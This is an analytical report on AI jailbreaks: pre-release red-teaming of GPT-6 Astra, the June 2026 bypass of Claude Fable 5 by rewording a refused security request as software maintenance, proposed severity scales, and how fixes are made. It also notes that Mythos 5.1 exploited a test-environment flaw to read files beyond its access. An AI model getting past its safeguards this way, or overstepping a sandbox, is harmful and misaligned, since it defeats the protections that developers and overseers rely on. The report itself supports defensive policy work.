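OpenAI hired four private security organisations that have tested several of its models to attack GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. They had grey-box access, including information about which safeguard had blocked a request. OpenAI reports that even with this access, they found no jailbreak that met its criteria.

However, a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked help that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model skilled enough to carry out the task. For hacking, OpenAI used ExploitBench to check how much skill remained. A technique that produced forbidden answers but made the model much worse at writing exploits might not have counted.

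OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Its searchers had the advantage of seeing both the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU hours to run Astra. That figure excludes the computing power used by the attacker models, so it can't be compared directly with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6.

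OpenAI also tried the fixed set of jailbreaks on which Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the two cheaper GPT-6 models. The table gives the percentage that each model refused:

| Model | Severe biology jailbreaks | Hacking jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.0% | 87.5% |

These percentages can understate the differences between models. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 56 to get one severe biology answer from Astra, about five with GPT-6 Sol and about four with GPT-6 Luna. For hacking, the average would be about 12 with Astra and five with GPT-6 Sol. An attacker would therefore do well to start with the cheaper models, if those models were capable enough for the task. The figures are for single answers from models without classifiers, so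 finding a universal jailbreak of the public product would be much harder.

A new model can also be less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, as GPT-6.2 was, so the time it takes to find a jailbreak for one model does not reliably predict how long it will take for the next.

Outside testing of the newest models is less consistent than it was for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. UK AISI tested Astra around the time of its release, but OpenAI's account of outside tests of Astra's safeguards covers only those by SecureBio and the four private organisations. UK AISI had jailbroken GPT-5.6 in every round, so its absence from that account makes Astra's good results harder to interpret.

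*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic made the model available only to US organisations at first. At least one outside partner tested the model, and Anthropic reports that the partner saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

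Mythos 5.1 is the restricted model, and its users already face fewer safeguards. For tiered access, it matters more how long experts would need to jailbreak Fable 5.1, the public version. Jones does not report whether UK AISI had a chance to try.

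## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was bypassed in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5. Some of those defenders got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and produced nothing that weaker models could not produce, but officials treated it as a national security threat.

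### From launch to shutdown

A week before the launch, President Trump had issued an executive order asking developers to show the government new models before releasing them. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But an official claimed that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined, according to Uren's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026).

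Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the week of the launch, found the bypass and promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the matter reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

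Shortly after 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. People on Anthropic's side say the officials cited a national security threat but would not describe it. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, used the models. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order took effect immediately and threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off all users. Axios' *How the world's top AI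 models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night about having to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

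### What the bypass produced

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down, and from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. Moussouris runs Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model wrote code demonstrating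 how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers' report discussed no new flaws in real software.

Fable 5's safeguards failed because repairing software and attacking it involve some of the same work. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and a good test of the repair may have to imitate the attack. The safeguards recognised the task when the researchers described it as a security review but not when they described it as maintenance. Blocking every maintenance request would make the model much less useful to programmers.

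Moussouris said on social media that this was "not a jailbreak", although she also described the researchers as trying to get past Fable 5's guardrails. It was a jailbreak under the broad CNAS definition, because the researchers reworded a request that the model had refused and the model then helped them. Anthropic classes it as a minor jailbreak, because the model did only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

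Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that did worst in the company's study of how well jailbroken models perform. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for these tasks.

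*Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that some officials similarly considered Amazon's document misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities, though it quotes none of them by name. More than 80 security executives and experts made the same argument in an open letter. Most had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about what the researchers found.

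However, if even Haiku 4.5 can exploit a flaw, testing a jailbroken Fable 5 on that flaw cannot show whether it has the much greater skill of Mythos 5. A better test would apply the same technique to flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 failed on those, the technique would be as harmless as Anthropic says. If it succeeded, the Amazon researchers would have found a way to unlock a restricted ability, even though they tested it only on easy examples. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its announcement does not discuss this limit of the replication or describe a test on the harder flaws.

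### Why officials were not persuaded

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the administration's AI czar but still advised the president, gave the fullest public account of the government's view. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call the bypass minor after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything and say that officials gave it no details of the weakness.

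Other officials made the stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That would amount to a universal jailbreak, at least for hacking. Neither Anthropic's nor Moussouris's description of the Amazon report supports the claim, and Fox Business does not say what the other five companies found.

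Lutnick gave another reason in his letter. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, it did not matter that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy ones, because if a simple change of wording got past one safeguard, a hostile state with far more time might get past the rest and reach abilities that GPT-5.5 did not have.

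Much of the deadlock arose because Anthropic judged the bypass by the help it had actually produced, while the government judged it by the abilities that remained behind the safeguards. Showing that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws addresses the help the bypass produced, but does little to address the government's worry about the remaining abilities.

The government's evidence is hard to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments but did not describe its findings. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Reports differ on the role of the National Security Agency (NSA). In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export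 controls on Anthropic*, a White House official said that officials had run Amazon's findings past the agency and felt they had "proof", while the New York Times reported that NSA officials played no part in the decision. Both could be true if the agency checked the findings and left the response to others.

The bypass also came at a bad time for Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in a long dispute with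 the Pentagon over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this influenced the decision.

If distrust of the Mythos list contributed to the shutdown, the problem was partly the vetting, not just the safeguards. In that case, the shutdown is a poor guide to how the government would respond to the same jailbreak of a model from a company it trusted.

### The arguments against a recall

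In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new models. A simple calculation supports this warning. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. If the government recalled a model for that long over every narrow jailbreak, and someone reported a new one on average 19 days after each return, the model would be offline half the time. Reports could easily come faster, since 0DIN counted 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day.

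Anthropic had also said at launch that jailbreaks were inevitable. One official thought this made matters worse, because the company had known the risk and released the model anyway. Anthropic's pre-launch evidence was less reassuring than its headline claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. CNAS notes that, according to the Fable 5 model card, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days.

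Moussouris went further than Anthropic, arguing that developers cannot remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making models worse at repairing software, because defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when an international agreement on export controls covered "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also applied to defenders sharing information about flaws and attacks. She spent years helping to renegotiate it.

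Moussouris's argument is persuasive about the requests in the report, but it also weakens the case for selling Fable 5 to the public. If a model cannot repair code well without revealing flaws, a stronger model should reveal subtler flaws during ordinary repairs. Anthropic wants to let only vetted users search for the most complex flaws, but it would have to enforce that limit while letting everyone else ask the same model to fix their code. Moussouris can accept that result because she thinks it helps defenders more than attackers, but it is harder to accept for a government that wants to keep Mythos-level skill away from foreign intelligence services.

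### A new classifier and a conditional return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 the next day.

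Anthropic's main technical change was to train a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a different technique. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

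Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. A blocked user may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8 with the tasks that prompted the shutdown. The classifier is useful mainly for harder tasks that Fable 5 could do but Opus 4.8 could not.

This protection causes more false alarms on honest users' harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised to reduce them but published no figure, so outsiders cannot compare this drawback with the benefit. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

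Anthropic also made commitments to the government. For models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with them. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and support for a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Separately, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

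Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes the bargain more loosely. According to Spencer Fane, it records Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal, so Anthropic still does not know how serious a jailbreak would have to be to cause another shutdown. Relations have since improved, and in September Lutnick told Axios that the administration trusted the company (*Lutnick*, 2026).

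### How a weakness in one tier closed both

The two tiers went offline together but came back separately:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5, for the public | Mythos 5, for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Government approves its return to more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted, but many other partners still waiting |
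| 1 July | Available worldwide again | Available to the approved US organisations |

The reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the public version, gave Mythos 5's vetted users nothing, because Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It led to those users losing access, rather than to strangers gaining the same access, because the government's fear of foreign intelligence services applied to the model both versions share. Some of the vetted users had been using it to protect critical infrastructure.

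Vetting did help some of them return sooner. Lutnick could attach a list of approved organisations to his letter of 26 June and exempt their foreign employees from the licence requirement. He could not have done this for the public, because Anthropic did not know the nationality of Fable 5's users. But the list gave the government a direct say in who belonged to the restricted tier. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After he lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when its remaining partners, many of them abroad, could regain access to Mythos 5.

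The public evidence suggests that Amazon's technique was far from a universal jailbreak, but it was enough to make officials doubt the safeguards. Anthropic lost both products for more than two weeks, even though it had thousands of hours of testing to support its case. A developer that sells one model in two tiers therefore has to convince the government, as well as itself, that a narrow failure of the safeguards will not become a broader one.

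## How should the severity of a jailbreak be judged?

During the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, policymakers could not tell from either side's public description how dangerous the bypass was, because neither description showed what an attacker could do with it that they could not do before. According to CNAS, Anthropic described the bypass's scope, calling it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it.

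The word "jailbroken" is uninformative about severity. It can describe a model that helps with routine debugging after a user rewords a refused request, or one that will break into a computer system for anyone who pastes in a prompt from the internet. A developer could reasonably leave the first problem unfixed for weeks, but the second might justify taking the model offline the same day.

Security teams have long shared a standard for rating ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic cited it as a precedent on 30 June, when it outlined a similar system for jailbreaks. In early July it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only hacking.

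### Four scores and one level

Under the draft, a grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks the technique works on | One software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
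| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to find those three, which lowers the capability gain score.

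The grader then adds up the scores, unless the capability gain is zero. With G, B, E and D standing for the four axes in the order of the table, the rule is:

provisional level = CJS-0 if G = 0; otherwise, the level whose range contains G + B + E + D

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale because the harm from a jailbreak is roughly proportional to the gain from each attack multiplied by the number of possible attacks and attackers, and multiplying quantities corresponds to adding their logarithms.

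Under the exception for zero capability gain, a harmless trick does not get a high rating just for being well known. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of inserting commands into a database, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

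The total score sets a minimum severity level. Graders may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known problem. This rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then lowering it, but the developer can still choose low scores in the first place.

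### The same output in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high, because the jailbreak would have given an attacker something extremely valuable. A jailbreak that produces exactly the same output today has zero capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the grader stops there and records CJS-0.

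Log4Shell also shows why graders need the power to raise a level. A technique that could find only this flaw would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total even in 2021. Yet a single unknown flaw in software that so many organisations run could do enormous damage. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a very similar case, in which a narrow or unreliable technique finds a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software.

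The floor presumably applies to one assessment at a time, since otherwise a jailbreak from 2021 would keep its old level forever. If a jailbreak's level later fell to zero, the tiered-access restriction it bypasses would also have lost its purpose. A developer protects very little by reserving an ability for vetted users when common tools already provide it.

### How the CNAS axes differ

Four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed four of its own:

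| CNAS axis | From least to most serious | Closest part of the CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one subject; many across several subjects | Breadth, but only within hacking |
| Depth | A single exchange; a long conversation; long autonomous work | No separate axis |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available help; severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
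| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; less skilled groups sharing methods; a prompt anyone can copy | Discoverability and part of ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition, because a jailbreak that works in a short chat may fail on a long hacking task. A CJS grader could account for this under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but two graders might do so differently. A separate depth axis would require them to record how long a task the jailbroken model had completed.

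CNAS does not score its four axes or say how to combine them, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about the overall severity. It is more specific about who should judge, proposing that CAISI and the NSA receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. The government would then match its response to the risk, with options ranging from a simple repair to identity checks for users or an end to public access. Anthropic's draft gives governments a common vocabulary, but officials could not decide whether to take any of these steps from a CJS-2 or CJS-3 rating alone.

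### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The June dispute makes a good test of the CJS scale because the two sides disagreed about the facts as well as the response. In this table, the officials' account is the strongest version that any of them gave, that the workaround unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos:

| Axis | Anthropic's account | The officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | At or near the top |
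| Breadth | Limited to routine work on several flaws | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low, if the researchers needed several manual steps | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Low if the technique stayed secret, high if simple rewording was enough | The same uncertainty |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The severity rating depends mainly on capability gain. On Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero, so the other three scores do not count, even if anyone could have guessed the technique. On the officials' account, capability gain and breadth would probably put the bypass in the upper half of the scale, even without knowing how easy it was to find or use.

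The scale is also very sensitive to small disagreements at the bottom of this axis. Suppose the other three scores add up to three points. A capability gain of zero makes the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of those points, while a gain of one brings the total to four. A grader who thinks Fable 5 found the flaws slightly faster or more reliably than GPT-5.5 could therefore assign a noticeably higher level than one who sees no difference.

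Testing Amazon's technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would have shown which side's score for capability gain was more accurate. But no CJS level could have resolved the officials' wider worry about hostile states, because a level describes one known jailbreak rather than the overall strength of a model's safeguards.

### Who should do the grading?

Developers currently grade most jailbreaks of their own models, often by criteria they do not publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this gives companies a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. One company may give its top rating to a jailbreak that another treats as minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that even these developers, though they listen,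 dispute how severe its findings are.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it. They ask each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the company would have to include it in published statistics. They want a third party to do the grading eventually.

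A public rubric would help least with capability gain, the score that matters most. To measure it properly, a grader needs to know what the model can do without its safeguards and what competing models can do on the same task. Developers and government testers can find this out, but most independent researchers cannot, so an outside grader would need privileged access as well as a rubric. A government grader would have that access, but in June officials made strong claims about the bypass without publishing the evidence, so having an agency do the grading would not by itself make the grades easier to check.

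Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern about the scale itself. If AI companies own and maintain the scale, they have the same credibility problem as software vendors that score their own flaws. The newsletter favours an outside owner such as OWASP, a security organisation that is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but the argument for an outside owner does not depend on which organisation is chosen.

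### A baseline that moves

When severity is measured against existing tools, a jailbreak can become less severe because a competitor releases a better model. This is sensible for a single jailbreak, because an attacker gains less from it once there is an easier alternative. But the scores don't measure the total danger. If every leading model could write the same devastating exploit and none had working safeguards, jailbreaking any one of them would give an attacker almost nothing new, and each jailbreak could be rated CJS-0.

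If a jailbreak is scored by what it adds to existing tools, the weakest safeguards in the industry could set the baseline for everyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are cheap to jailbreak. If a grader counts the jailbroken versions of those models as existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable 5 scores only for what Fable 5 can do beyond them. It scores higher if the grader counts only what those models do with their safeguards working. Counting the jailbroken versions is more realistic about what attackers can get, but it rewards a developer for its competitors' weak safeguards. Graders would at least need to state which tools they compared the jailbreak with, and on what date.

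0DIN, a bug bounty programme that covers other companies' models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 25% of the score depends on the share of tested developers affected and 15% on the share of tested models. Flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output make up 30% each. A technique with full marks for flexibility and danger would score 10 if it worked on every model tested from five developers. It would score 6.8 if it worked on only one developer's models and those made up a fifth of the models tested. The score is useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but it can mislead when applied to tiered access, because a jailbreak that works on just one model may be the worst of all if that model has abilities no other model has.

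### What the scale leaves out

Biology has no equivalent shared scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that outsiders who report jailbreaks related to biological weapons to OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programmes cannot see the rubric the company will use. They suggest that developers draw on any existing standards, such as BioTIER.

Adapting the CJS to biology would require changing how its axes are assessed, not just their names. Capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion, because testers cannot safely check instructions for a dangerous virus the way they can test an exploit on a spare computer. Ease of weaponization would have to account for laboratory skill, materials and equipment as well as skill with prompts. Breadth might also deserve less weight, because a single answer could remove the main obstacle in a weapons project.

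Even within cybersecurity, a severity score can lead to bad decisions if people use it alone. The newsletter Resilient Cyber notes that the US government used CVSS scores for years to set deadlines for fixing software flaws, then switched to a method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are already using a flaw. It cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The newsletter also argues that jailbreak scores should reflect what the model can access, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers.

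For tiered access, evidence of actual use is probably the more important addition. An attacker with an ordinary account can often choose which tools to connect to the model, so the danger depends less on how any one company has deployed it. Anthropic does consider use when deciding how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, and it promises to start deploying countermeasures once it confirms such a case.

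### From one company's draft to an industry proposal

Anthropic called its July document an early draft and invited criticism. On 10 November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. It is unclear whether the Forum meant to revise the July draft or replace it.

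The Forum's proposal is more likely to become a common standard than one from Anthropic alone, because the Forum includes competitors that had no part in the July draft. But in November it was still only a proposal, and the Forum represents the companies whose models the proposal would be used to grade.

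## How quickly are jailbreaks reported and fixed, and do the fixes last?

In the few cases with public dates, developers that acted on a reported jailbreak seem to have blocked it within about three to seven weeks. Other reports went unanswered for months. A fix usually stops the reported technique and close variants, but skilled testers have repeatedly found similar jailbreaks afterwards because the underlying weakness remains. Reporting a jailbreak is also harder than reporting an ordinary software flaw. Several large developers have no proper channel for it, and the two that pay for reports of the most dangerous jailbreaks require finders to keep them confidential.

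### From report to retest

When a researcher reports a prompt that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to write working attacks, OpenAI says its staff follow a cycle of reproducing the jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again.

A jailbreak can be difficult to reproduce because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that worked for the researcher may fail when OpenAI's staff try it. They may need the whole conversation, the exact model and its settings. They also need to know how often the jailbreak works, or they can't tell whether a fix has stopped it. If a jailbreak works one time in five, five tries will all fail about a third of the time even without a fix (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Staff would need 14 tries to bring the chance of that below 5%.

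The developer also has to decide how urgent the problem is. When four private security organisations attacked GPT-5.6 before its launch, OpenAI first checked whether each technique drew forbidden answers on several examples, with separate marking schemes for biology and cybersecurity. It then tried the successful techniques on long hacking tasks and gave the highest priority to those that still worked.

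A developer can fix a jailbreak in any of its safeguards. It can add the jailbreak, variations on it, and similar-looking harmless requests to a classifier's training data and retrain the classifier, or it can train the model itself to refuse. Retraining a classifier is usually quicker than retraining the model, because the classifier is smaller and does only one job. OpenAI's reasoning monitor checks answers against a written policy, so the company can presumably close some gaps by rewriting the policy.

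Staff then run the original attack again, ideally with variants, and check how many more harmless requests the new safeguard blocks. OpenAI keeps running its own automated search for jailbreaks after launch and has a rapid response team for those that turn up while customers are using the model.

### Why a fix is not a patch

A software patch can remove an error completely. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 letters, and an attacker can use the crash to take over the computer. A programmer can add a check that rejects any name over 100 letters. The check fixes the flaw for every long name, including names nobody has tried.

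Developers fix a jailbreak by moving the model's learned boundary between allowed and blocked requests so that the known jailbreak and similar ones are blocked. The model is still capable of doing what the attacker wanted, and other ways of disguising the request may still get through. Software patches sometimes miss variants of a flaw too, but a programmer can often find the faulty code and work out which inputs reach it, whereas no single line of code causes a jailbreak.

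When the developer of a closed model fixes a jailbreak, the fix applies to every user at once because the safeguards run on the developer's own servers. This is a big advantage over software patches that customers have to install themselves, which can take months.

A developer can work on weak spots in a model's refusals and still end up with slightly worse results on the most dangerous requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added biology training data in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 98.9% of benign biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but the share of severe requests it handled safely fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI had also changed much else about the model, so the new data may not have caused the drop.

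Some fixes would also make a model less useful to defenders. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that LayerX, a security company, told Anthropic about a loophole that could let hackers use Claude to steal sensitive data. Weeks later, in mid-May, the loophole was still open. Closing it might have prevented attacks on networks, but it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to defend their own networks. In June, Willison quoted a similar objection about the Fable 5 bypass. A developer may therefore have a good reason to leave a reported jailbreak open, and an outsider can't easily tell that decision from neglect.

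### Blocking a family of jailbreaks from one example

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues accepted that some jailbreaks would work and asked how quickly a developer could block a whole class of them after seeing only a few examples. Much early research had instead looked for a safeguard that nobody could get past. In the method Peng and colleagues proposed, a language model writes many variations on each observed jailbreak, a step they call proliferation, and the developer uses the variations to adapt a safeguard.

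The researchers compared five ways of doing this. The best one trained a classifier to screen incoming prompts. With just one example of each jailbreaking strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

If a jailbreak originally works 48% of the time, a 240-fold cut would reduce its success rate to 0.2%, or one success in 500 tries. A 15-fold cut would reduce it to 3.2%, or about one in 31. Someone who had copied the jailbreak from a forum would probably give up, but someone who knew how to vary it might succeed in an afternoon, unless the developer noticed the failed attempts and closed the account.

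The experiment also started only once the developer had seen the jailbreak. If an attacker keeps a technique private, the developer has no example to learn from unless its monitoring catches one. Rapid response therefore works best against the jailbreaks that spread most widely, which are also the ones that do most to undermine tiered access.

### Did later fixes hold?

OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 cut the success rate of its best automated jailbreak from 10% to 0%, but the 0% applies only to that attack. A harder test would have been to run the search again on the new safeguards and measure the success rate of the best jailbreak it found.

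UK AISI attacked the model again after each set of fixes. It found universal jailbreaks every time and expected to find more. OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings of the four private organisations that tested the model before launch, but says only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported.

The last step of the cycle was incomplete for GPT-5.5 because UK AISI could not check OpenAI's final fix. The fix may have worked, but the people best placed to find a way around it had no chance to try before launch.

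Many fixes for known techniques seem to last. Most of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues studied no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers, and far fewer of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic may not have known about all the jailbreaks that still worked.

A new model can also bring back an old weakness. OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model. Text classifiers are easier to carry over, and OpenAI used an updated version of the ones from GPT-5.5 and earlier models for all three GPT-5.6 models.

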